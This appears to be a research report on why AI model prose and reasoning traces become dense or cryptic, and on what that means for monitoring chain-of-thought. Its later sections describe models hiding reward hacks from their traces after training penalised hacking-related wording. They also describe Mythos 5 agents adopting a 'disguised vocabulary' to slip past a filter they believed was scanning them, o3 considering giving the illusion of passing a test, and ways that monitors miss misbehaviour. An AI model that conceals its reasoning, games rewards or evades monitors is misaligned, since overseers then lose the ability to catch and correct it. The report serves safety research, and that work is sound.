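The evidence from human writing is less direct. In chats, most of the nine larger models used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than film and television subtitles do. Some of the difference may come from the type of text, since subtitles are mostly spoken dialogue and the models often gave written advice.

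All nine models used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects with animate verbs than people did, but this comparison covers only the essays. The human writers were American students in grades 6 to 12 whose essays had scored 5 or 6 out of 6. Experienced adult writers might use more unusual wording, which would narrow the gap.

### From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described it as a major step up from Opus 5. Clark and colleagues found that it also wrote more plainly, scoring lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of three settings). In eight comparisons, the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap.

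The 21 comparisons are not independent, because several measures use the same text and two of them measure how predictable the words are. Even so, difficulty can't easily explain the drop, because both models received the same topics, programs and assignments. The drop also shows that a more capable model doesn't necessarily write more densely.

*AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, found a similar change in articles on 9,974 topics. It measured how far each model's overall word use diverged from that of human articles published before ChatGPT. Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) reports a divergence of 0.064 for Opus 5 and 0.052 for Opus 5.5. For OpenAI's models, the divergence rose by 8 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

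Opus 5.5 also wrote longer answers in shorter sentences. Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, found that the average answer rose from 453 to 481 words, while the average sentence fell from 12.14 to 10.03 words. *AI 写作特征减少* (杨, 2026) reported these figures on the Chinese news site DoNews. An evaluator who measured density by answer length would have concluded that the newer model was harder to read.

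In *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, The Physics arXiv Blog (2026) takes the improvement as a sign that readability is a training choice. That is plausible, but the measurements don't show whether Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 specifically to be readable or whether another change made it more readable.

### Training a small model to save words

Clark and colleagues could not retrain a frontier model, so they tested their explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into a sentence. One description gives the action as "mail", the person acting as "he", the recipient as "the kids" and the object as "a book". Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct, but the first is one token shorter.

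Each sentence received the reward

reward = c · f − λ · n.

Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if it doesn't, f is 1 if the format is right and 0 if it isn't, n is the number of tokens, and λ is the length penalty per token. With λ = 0.03, a correct sentence of 7 tokens scores 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, and one of 8 tokens scores 0.76.

In two other choices in the training set, "the book (that) the professor wrote" and "knew (that) the answer was wrong", leaving out "that" made the text one token shorter. In a fourth choice, between "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", both versions had the same length. The researchers weighted tokens equally, as in Dr. GRPO, so the length bias of ordinary GRPO did not affect the result.

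In half of the training runs, they also penalised the model for drifting away from its original habits. If β is the strength of that second penalty and Δ the number of tokens saved, the best balance between the two penalties satisfies

ln(new odds of the short version) = ln(old odds) + λΔ/β.

If β = 0.04, λ = 0.03 and the short version saves one token, the formula adds 0.75 to the log-odds of choosing it, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1. A model that originally chose the short version half the time would then choose it 68 percent of the time, or 92 percent if λ were 0.1. Without the drift penalty, nothing offsets the short version's small advantage, so the model can eventually choose it almost every time.

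The results followed this pattern. Without the drift penalty, every length penalty tested produced an almost total preference for the short version, above 98 percent for both constructions with an optional "that". With the drift penalty, the preference grew more gradually. People include "that" more often when the following words are hard to predict. The trained model largely lost this variation, although its sentences were still correct.

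With neither penalty, the final share of short versions ranged from 0 to 100 percent across runs. Reinforcement learning could thus make the model settle on one wording even when the reward didn't favour it, and the length penalty determined which one.

#### Limited transfer

Clark and colleagues then tested constructions that had not appeared in training. The tendency to leave out "that" carried over to "was sure (that) the door was locked" and "so (that) we could follow along". Only one of four less similar constructions shifted. It moved from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the drift penalty.

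The model already strongly preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", so that test had little room to show a change. But the model also didn't shift from passive to active sentences, or from "in order to catch the train" to "to catch the train", even though the short versions usually save two tokens. Clark and colleagues describe the result as a tendency to compress information. The tests better fit a narrower reading, in which the model learned mainly to omit "that" and shows little sign of a general preference for compact writing.

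The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even if the model isn't told to write densely. It doesn't show that such penalties caused the stacked nouns and unusual verbs in frontier models, whose training Clark and colleagues couldn't observe.

### How far length penalties explain the style

Developers train models to write less. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA method that cut output by more than 70 percent without losing accuracy. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with a penalty that applies as a response approaches its maximum length. These methods were developed for models whose output is largely reasoning, so they would affect the density of final answers only if brevity learned in reasoning carried over to those answers. The limited transfer in the Qwen experiment gives that idea only modest support.

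A model under a length penalty can also drop content before it compresses its language. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) trained a model to summarise job descriptions for another language model to read. The chosen version shortened typical descriptions by 93 percent, but a terse, note-like style appeared only when the length penalty was high. A mild penalty may therefore leave the prose readable.

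Length penalties also don't fully explain the style. Opus 5's default answers were longer than those of earlier Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, but Clark and colleagues found them denser than Opus 5.5's. A model can phrase things compactly and still include far too much.

Some figurative phrases don't save words. The DAIR.AI lesson *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* repeats Anthropic's advice against "mannered" prose, such as "a dial worth turning" for "a parameter worth varying". Both phrases have four words, so a length penalty gives little reason to prefer the metaphor. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 rate articles for this kind of writing. Opus 5.5 scored 37 percent lower than Opus 5 but still about 1.6 times as high as human writers. Another part of training may produce these phrases. Clark and colleagues mention earlier research linking overused words to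 training on human ratings.

### Does density rise with difficulty?

Clark and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the questions within each setting, so we can't answer this from their study. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 682 legal questions that called for short written answers, at three levels of complexity. Low-complexity questions ask, for example, which authority is responsible for a matter. Medium-complexity questions include legal requirements and exceptions, and high-complexity questions involve conflicting laws or competing rights.

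The researchers measured readability with the Fernández-Huerta index, a formula for Spanish based on features such as sentence and word length. Higher scores mean easier text. By this measure, the models' answers became only slightly denser as the questions became more complex, averaging 42.8 on low-complexity questions, 40.5 on medium ones and 37.4 on high ones.

Legal experts' reference answers changed much more, from 52.5 on low-complexity questions to 37.7 on high-complexity ones. The experts answered simple questions plainly, while the models wrote fuller and more technical prose even when the question didn't need it. On low-complexity questions, experts and models differed by 9.7 points, nearly twice the 5.4-point difference between the models' answers to the simplest and most complex questions. This fits a habit of dense writing better than a strong response to difficulty.

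The models gave more correct answers to medium-complexity questions than to low-complexity ones, because many low-complexity questions required an exact fact, such as which judge had decided a case. If density reflected the risk of failure, answers to the low-complexity questions should have been denser than answers to the medium ones, but they were easier to read.

Dense answers were not clearly worse either. Models that wrote longer answers scored higher for correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.78, partly because the scoring gave credit for extra correct content. Longer sentences also lower the readability score, which can make dense writing look like a sign of quality. After Manrique and colleagues controlled for length, the correlation between readability and correctness across the 15 models was −0.31, which is not statistically significant in so small a sample. This comparison across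 models is weak evidence about whether the denser of two answers to the same question is more likely to be wrong.

The readability formula also can't detect missing words or unexplained labels, and it can give a telegraphic note a better score because its sentences are short. The legal results are therefore better evidence about long, technical sentences than about the shorthand of coding agents.

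Training could make models terser on easy questions. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a length penalty that applies only to correct responses and particularly targets simple questions. If such a penalty affected wording as well as length, the most compressed text could come from problems that were easy for the model.

#### Long working sessions

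Answers can also become denser over a long task. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after many tool calls (steps in which the model runs a program or searches files), Fable 5 can produce "dense arrow-chain shorthand" and refer to reasoning that the user never saw. Anthropic suggests telling the model to drop the vocabulary it built up while working, and recommends keeping reports short by selecting what to include rather than compressing the sentences.

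Hard tasks often take longer, so the report on a hard task may be dense because the session was long. An easy but tedious task could have the same effect. Clark and colleagues found smaller differences between original and paraphrase in the essays, which answered a single prompt, than in the chats and coding sessions. They speculate that long exchanges encourage compression, but the essays also differ from the chats and coding sessions in subject and style. Comparing early and late replies within the same session would test the effect of length more directly, and comparing easy and hard tasks after the same number of turns would show whether difficulty has a separate effect.

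## Reports of cryptic reasoning in deployed models

Reasoning traces can be much harder to read than the dense final answers that users complain about. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from case reports by people who have seen raw traces. The reports show that some leading models write cryptically and that part of the text can be deciphered. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, and they don't show that cryptic reasoning leads to wrong answers.

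### Odd words in OpenAI's models

The most detailed account comes from Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and hidden goals. Apollo works with OpenAI, so Schoen has read many reasoning traces that the public can't see. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, he says words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "marinade" and "vantage" keep recurring in them.

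The interview goes through one trace in detail, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its safety training. The model has to fill in a survey about what powers a future version of itself should have. While listing possible upgrades, it mentions internet access and adds "makes illusions". It then considers whether "there is prior tasks across illusions foundation". The sentences around these phrases are mostly understandable, so a reader can follow the general plan but not every step.

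Schoen informally estimates that the odd words make sense about a third of the time. In those cases "illusions" has roughly its ordinary meaning, as when the model considers giving the illusion of passing a test. He warns that this may be a streetlight effect, since readers most easily recognise the uses that resemble normal English. At other times "disclaim illusions" stands alone with no clear meaning.

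When this training began, the words were about as rare as in web text from 2017, and they became far more common as it went on. They appeared more often per token of reasoning on GPQA's science questions than on tests of the model's alignment, so they aren't just a reaction to strange or suspicious scenarios. The mix also differed between tasks, with "marinade" common in some and "illusions" in others.

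Other terms had a steadier meaning. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo reported that o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often as training continued, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might judge the model from outside the scenario. "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, stood for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. It appeared more often than "OpenAI" in five test scenarios, though at most only about once in 2,900 tokens. The researchers needed extensive manual reading to spot terms like "watchers".

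Some of the strangeness came from the prompt. In the survey task, Schoen mistyped "later deployment" as "layer deployment", and models discussed the layer deployment as if it were a real thing. The prompt also began with the label "aid", which he had copied from an existing software framework, and models confidently invented meanings for it. Someone who saw only the trace could easily mistake both terms for the model's own jargon.

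This evidence mostly concerns o3 during training, but some of the habits persist in later models. Schoen points to traces that other researchers extracted from commercial models through a loophole that has since closed. The phrase "Let's craft", which o3 often writes when it starts preparing an answer, appears in several generations of models. From GPT-5 onwards, some traces also replace the last word of a sentence with a blank in quotation marks. The official summaries that came with the extracted traces were noticeably smoother and more cheerful than the originals, so a readable summary is poor evidence that the trace itself is readable.

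Asking the model for a translation doesn't help much either. When Schoen's team asked models in the ordinary chat what the odd words in their traces meant, the models didn't seem to recognise them. Hidden traces "really are just text", as the software engineer Armin Ronacher points out, but they can differ greatly in style from the model's answers.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In July 2026, a user shared what appeared to be raw reasoning from Claude Fable 5, which had surfaced in the web interface while the model worked on a hard programming problem. The text consisted of terse fragments and apparently included logical symbols. People online disagreed about whether the model had malfunctioned or its reasoning normally looked like this. This excerpt alone can't settle the question, because it came without the rest of the trace or any ordinary traces for comparison.

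Anthropic had already described similar text in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, although most of that testing doesn't cover Fable 5. It found Mythos 5's reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The difference was usually jargon or telegraphic writing, but rarely, a passage was almost completely illegible.

The assessment includes an extreme example from near the end of training, in which the model is solving a card puzzle. In most long attempts at this puzzle, the text starts in understandable language but gradually becomes an incomprehensible mix of invented jargon, emojis and unusual punctuation. The model typically returns to normal language shortly before it uses a tool or replies to a person, so a clear final answer doesn't mean that the reasoning was clear.

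Someone who knows card games can follow parts of the example. The puzzle looks like a version of FreeCell, in which a player can park single cards in spare cells. On that reading, "{6♠ 9♥}+1" means that two cards occupy cells and one cell is free, and "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL" means that all three cells are occupied. An arrow marks a move. Whenever a card in the excerpt moves onto another, the card beneath is of the opposite colour and one rank higher, as FreeCell requires. A row of skulls appears where four cards would need the three cells at once.

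So the passage is much less random than it looks, but not all of it is efficient notation. Hyphens join almost every word, which probably uses more tokens than spaces would, because tokenizers usually put a space in the same token as the word after it. The German curse "verdammt" and a long scream in capital letters don't help solve the puzzle.

### Competing explanations

The most impressive explanation would be useful compression, in which a model that works on hard problems develops short labels for ideas it uses often, as specialists do. One participant in the forum discussion *The slogan strikes again* is excited by "auto-compressing behavior" in Mythos and Sonnet 5 for this reason. The card notation fits this explanation reasonably well.

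Pressure to save tokens does not explain the o3 traces well. o3 often copies out the whole question before answering, which a model under strong pressure to save tokens should soon stop doing. Repeating "disclaim" or "illusions" many times doesn't save tokens either. The repetition might still help the model, because research on open models suggests that a model can do some computation while writing apparently empty tokens, such as rows of dots. Schoen thinks the odd words are much closer to noise than to a hidden code, though he suspects that the model gets some use out of them.

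Another explanation is that the meanings of words drift during training. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't score wording, so nothing corrects these shifts. The changing use of "watchers" is good evidence of drift because OpenAI and Apollo could follow the same word through training. Drift can happen even if the new wording is no shorter or better than English. Schoen compares the result to hurried notes on a phone, which make sense to their writer but may be obscure to anyone else.

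An odd word can also become a habit without being useful, because training reinforces all the text of a successful attempt and the word may happen to appear in many such attempts. A later model trained on the earlier model's traces can inherit the habit. Schoen's best guess, which combines this explanation with drift, is that the words first become common through repetition and then sometimes acquire a use.

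Safety training may have added to the problem in o3. According to a reply in *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, Schoen thinks the most likely cause of the lost legibility was a stage of safety training in which the model learned to imitate example traces. That seems to conflict with his finding that odd words spread earlier, during capabilities training. But the two stages may have had different effects. In other online comments, Schoen says that meanings shifted during capabilities training, while the long repetitive loops came mostly from safety training.

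#### Is the shorthand human?

Posters on web forums also argue that the shorthand comes from people. Language models learn from human writing that includes rough notes, and a trace may imitate them. The main example is DeepSeek V3.2, which had a length penalty in training. Given puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it started in fairly complete sentences, then dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and abbreviated the animals' names.

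These abbreviations were a poor way to save tokens. "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 with the words written out. People save effort by writing fewer letters, so imitation of human writing explains the abbreviations better than compression does. DeepSeek's occasional Chinese phrases also contained a typical human typing error, in which one character replaces another that sounds the same.

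Critics replied that this argument doesn't account for o3, whose traces contain phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" that nobody would write in their notes. They also objected that a trace can become unreadable without becoming a new language, since familiar words can gradually take on unfamiliar meanings. Defenders answered that o3 is an outlier and that most other developers' models, including more capable ones, write far more readable traces.

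Comparing models from different developers can't settle whether reasoning traces become less readable when developers don't train for readability, because developers rarely disclose whether they do. If a developer does, readable traces show only that the training worked. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is more informative because its developer described its training. Its hard-to-read text supports the view that readability can decline without such training. But R1-Zero mixed languages, which is a different problem from giving English words new meanings.

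Readers' unfamiliarity with a term can add to any of these causes. One of o3's traces contains the phrase "OpenAI autop grader", which looks like gibberish. In the discussion of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming*, a commenter suggests that "autop" is short for AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically. This is a guess, but it fits how the model uses the word. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and find meaning in text that has none.

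#### Deliberate concealment

A model might also write cryptically to hide something. The original post in the discussion of OpenAI's myopia claims that o3's traces were "clearly optimized for illegibility" to its monitors. The reply objects that o3 scored as more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude's traces are much easier to read. Odd vocabulary alone is weak evidence of concealment, since drift and leftovers from training can also produce it.

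Anthropic reports one case in which models tried to disguise their language. Several Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems accidentally ended up in the same working directory, where they shut down each other's programs. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and causing the shutdowns, and they decided to use a "disguised vocabulary". The incident shows that a model can choose to obscure its text if it believes someone is screening it. It doesn't explain the illegible reasoning in the card puzzle, where Anthropic found little sign of deception.

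#### Telling the explanations apart

Editing traces could separate three of the explanations. Researchers would take a cryptic passage, delete the odd text or translate it into plain English, and let the model continue from there. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | After deleting the odd text | After translating it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | Accuracy falls | The passage gets much longer, but accuracy holds if there is room for it |
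| Drift | Accuracy falls | Length and accuracy hardly change |
| Leftovers | Accuracy stays the same | Readers can't agree on a translation |

Deleting text also removes tokens that the model might use for computation, so the test needs a third version with neutral filler of the same length. Several people could test for unfamiliarity by studying a model's traces and then independently translating new passages. If practice makes their translations agree, the text has a stable meaning that newcomers miss. Researchers could test for concealment by telling the model in some attempts that a filter is scanning its trace and checking whether the wording changes.

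Feng and colleagues' experiments with failed branches show that this kind of editing is practical, but a suitable model is hard to find. Schoen notes that the open-weight gpt-oss-120b doesn't have the degraded language of OpenAI's closed models, so for now the companies themselves are best placed to run these tests.

### Striking traces and ordinary ones

People share traces because they are strange, so the shared examples don't show how often a model writes gibberish. If one trace in 10,000 turns into gibberish and users run the model a million times, they will get 100 such traces, enough to fill many online discussions, while the 999,900 ordinary ones attract no attention. The same 100 examples could also come from a model that writes gibberish half the time but whose reasoning users rarely see.

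The company reports only partly solve this problem. OpenAI and Apollo counted words across whole sets of attempts, which is much better evidence of frequency than screenshots. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training and found illegible reasoning only in long attempts at a few kinds of task. It chose the card puzzle as an extreme case and gave no overall rate. Training tasks also differ from what users ask, so even a complete count of training transcripts would not give the rate in everyday use.

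### Whether cryptic reasoning is more often wrong

The evidence on whether cryptic reasoning accompanies errors is indirect and mixed. In o3, the odd words became more common during training that rewarded successful answers, so the more cryptic versions were presumably also more capable. Within a single version, however, the words often appear in repetitive loops where the model seems stuck, as when it writes "I need to get marinade out of my brain". Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex mixed words from other languages into its reasoning. Many of these words made sense in context, but they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into loops.

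Versions of a model that write more cryptically could therefore give better answers, while within any one version the more cryptic attempts are less accurate. This would be another case of Simpson's paradox. Neither Schoen's account nor Anthropic's review of the card puzzle reports how often cryptic attempts succeed. A fair test would compare attempts of similar length at the same problem, because Mythos 5's illegible passages appear in long attempts, which are often less accurate anyway.

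Computer-checked proofs show that correctness and readability are separate properties. A program such as Lean verifies that every formal step follows from earlier ones, so people can know that a proof is valid without understanding it, though they still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. An AI system can therefore produce a verified proof that no mathematician finds illuminating, and it can also write an elegant argument that contains a hidden mistake.

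Without such a program, checking can take far longer than the original work. Schoen recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that a model had done some of Anthropic's cryptography research in about a week and that verifying it had taken about two months, though he wasn't sure of the figures. He said such work is hard to follow because of the subject and the expertise it requires, even when the model isn't obscuring anything. An expert can spend weeks on a proof in which every sentence is clear, so slow checking is not a reliable sign of cryptic writing, let alone of a mistake.

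## What length and legibility tell someone monitoring a model

Someone monitoring a model may be able to tell from its reasoning trace that an answer is probably wrong. They may also be able to see how the model reached the answer, for instance whether it did the task or found a way around it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (AISI, 2026) covers both uses, and defines monitorability to include what an observer can learn from a system's actions and outputs as well as from its trace.

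In pooled tests, a long trace is more likely to end in a wrong answer, but it also gives an observer more to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that a smaller model with more reasoning effort can be easier to monitor than a larger one with less. Someone who wants to know what the model did therefore has reason to prefer long traces, even if accuracy alone would be some reason to prefer short ones.

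Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, set out the tests behind that result. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer. A process test asks which method the model used. An outcome-property test asks whether the result has a certain property, such as cheating on a programming task. The score, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

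g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of harmless cases passed)

A monitor that catches 80 percent of real cases and passes 90 percent of harmless ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it passes no harmless cases. Guan and colleagues also found that asking the model follow-up questions improved monitorability, but OpenAI's models did not seem to recognise their own odd vocabulary when Schoen's team asked about it.

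### Whether a weaker model can continue the trace

A trace can be short and tidy but omit steps the reader needs. "The answer is 5" has no repetition or backtracking, but it explains nothing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured legibility in two ways. They scored 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models for length, repetition and backtracking, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify steps that reversed course or switched strategy. They then tested whether a weaker model could use the traces.

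For this second test, they gave part of a correct trace to Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, two small models without reasoning training, and let the model finish the problem in up to 1,024 tokens. They repeated this with longer and longer parts of the trace. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy across all these lengths.

Suppose the researchers reveal a trace in fifths. With a clear trace, the weak model's accuracy might be 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, which averages 60 percent. With a trace that skips the important steps and then states the answer, it might be 10, 10, 10, 20 and 100 percent, which averages 30 percent. A second-order score measures how evenly the help arrives. If hₓ is the share of traces on which the weak model first succeeds at point x, and there are n points, the score is

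−Σ hₓ ln hₓ / ln n.

It is 1 if first successes are spread evenly over the trace, and 0 if they always come at the same point.

The problems came from MATH, GPQA and the logic section of the American law school entrance test. For six of the 12 models, average accuracy and rank on each measure (1 is best) were:

| Model | Accuracy | Brevity | Little repetition | Little backtracking | First-order transfer |
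|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Long, repetitive traces were often the most useful to a weaker model. This usefulness, called transfer utility, correlated with length at 0.68, but length does not account for all of it, since the ranking stayed similar after a correction for length (0.73 correlation with the original). To check whether some traces scored well merely by stating the answer early, the researchers ranked them again using only the parts before the answer first appeared. The ranking was much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84.

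There is only weak evidence for Roytburg and colleagues' conclusion that the most accurate models write less legible traces. They base it on a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the 12 models' overall ranks on the two measures correlate at only −0.17, and Kimi-K2-Thinking is near the top on both. The low transfer utility rank of gpt-oss-120b does show that an accurate model can write economical traces that a weaker one can't follow. Training does little to discourage such traces. Among correct answers, the scores from three reward models, which rate text for use in training, barely rose with transfer utility.

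The test covers only problems that all 12 models solved, so it provides little evidence about traces at the edge of a model's ability. The readers were also very small models, which may need steps that a person would skip.

### Whether legible traces are easier to check

Roytburg and colleagues next had three small models judge whether traces reached the right answer. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures on problems that most of the 12 models got wrong. In others, a larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end with as few other changes as possible.

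On MATH, models with higher transfer utility were easier to check. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor, transfer utility correlated with precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) at 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. After a correction for length, the correlations fell to 0.84 and 0.48. The monitor's F1 score on natural errors was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.47 for gpt-oss-120b.

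Part of that gap may be unrelated to legibility. Because gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the 12 models, it may have had fewer wrong natural traces, which alone would make a larger share of the flags false alarms. The planted errors are a fairer comparison, and on those gpt-oss-120b scored 0.83, compared with 0.93 for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

On the law school puzzles with planted errors, legible traces reduced false alarms but did not help the monitor catch more errors. On GPQA's science questions, the correlation of 0.77 for planted errors vanished after the correction for length, and for natural errors it was −0.71. The researchers' explanation is that a monitor can recheck arithmetic or logic from the trace itself, but a small model can't judge a chemistry claim without the relevant knowledge, however clearly another model has written it.

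A monitor can be less capable than the model it watches, though. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, GPT-4o read the reasoning traces of the more capable o3-mini to find reward hacking, which means earning a task's reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Reading the traces could work far better than watching only actions and outputs.

### How far models can control their traces

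A trace is better evidence if the model can't easily shape it to please an observer. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models could control their reasoning when told how to reason. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking questions from five benchmarks, including GPQA and a set of real software bugs, and adding instructions such as reasoning only in lowercase, avoiding certain keywords or ending every sentence with a given word.

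The 13 models complied in between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of traces. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised compliance only slightly. An automated search found prompts that improved compliance, but the gains generalized poorly to new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Some of the effect of length may be simple arithmetic, because a longer trace offers more chances to slip. If a model slips at random once every 2,000 tokens on average, it completes a trace of L tokens without a slip with probability

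e^(−L/2,000).

That is 61 percent for 1,000 tokens and 0.7 percent for 10,000. Control may also be weaker on harder problems, since models tend to write more on them. This is only an inference, because the experiment varied the amount of reasoning, not the difficulty of the questions.

A model with low compliance may still be able to hide something. Concealing a shortcut may require leaving out only a sentence or two, while writing 10,000 tokens in lowercase requires control throughout. OpenAI acknowledges that following a user's instruction is only a stand-in for what a model might do if it had its own reasons to evade a monitor.

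The ceiling of 15.4 percent also doesn't hold for every model. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any other current model. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

#### Changes over a model's life

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace, and so can training on text that other models wrote. This is less reassuring than a result from March, in which a small Olmo model's control score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

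The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning style, but other training might. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that more reinforcement learning makes a trace more or less trustworthy.

The November study also measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. They did better when their base model had lower perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Perplexity is

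e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers work hard to lower this number, since it generally makes models more capable. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect on unwritten reasoning.

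OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. draganover (2026) draws the same conclusion from a wider range of evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and wants every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in its own models.

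### Work that leaves no text

A short trace on a hard problem used to suggest that the model had either found the problem easy or given up. A third possibility, that the model did much of the work without writing it down, has become more plausible. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

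AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing it in very long traces. That agrees with OpenAI's March result and is another reason to treat short traces with more caution than long ones. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

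A change in architecture could further weaken the link between how much a model computes and how much it writes. An ordinary transformer passes each token once through a fixed stack of layers. If a problem needs more computation than one pass provides, the model has to write an intermediate result and continue from there. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it chooses the next token. The intermediate results stay inside the model as lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

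Suppose two models each have 60 layers, and one loops through its layers four times for each token. The looped model performs 240 layer passes per token, so a trace of 1,000 tokens involves as many passes as 4,000 tokens from the other model. If the number of loops is fixed, traces may still get longer as tasks grow, and an evaluator could adjust for the difference. If the model can loop more often on hard problems, the extra computation may not appear in the token count. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that some tasks need more tokens as they grow, but their proofs assume that only a fixed amount of information can contribute to each token, which may not describe such a model well.

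OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may work this way. draganover notes that it is "reportedly" a looped transformer, a claim from an article in The Information that Marcus (2026) discussed in *Red Alert* on 2 September. OpenAI's own tests provide better evidence for the effect on monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, the safety document published with it, which says that Astra's traces contain less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" than those of earlier models. That result holds whatever the architecture is, but it doesn't show that looping is the cause, because lower perplexity could have the same effect.

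A short, clean trace is therefore much better evidence about the answer than about the method. On ordinary mathematics problems, a correct answer is more likely when the trace is short and clean. But such a trace is weak evidence about whether the model used a leaked answer or tampered with a test, because the model may not have needed to write about either. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

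### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make traces look cleaner while behaviour gets worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well as to its results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures.

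During training, hacking-related wording became 61 percent less frequent. But solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacks less often.

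To see what this would mean for a monitor, take 1,000 attempts and suppose that 100 of them contain a hack at the start. If the number of hacks rises by the same 26 percent as the associated features, Google's figures imply the following:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a hack | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
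| Traces without a mention that hide a hack | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The true number of hacks rose by a quarter, but a monitor that found every mention would have reported a 10 percent fall. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a 61 percent fall, and anyone relying on it would have concluded that the training had largely worked.

Accidentally showing a model's reasoning traces to its graders during training does not always do visible damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines cases in which OpenAI let the models grading its training attempts see the traces. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic has made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos and Opus 4.6.

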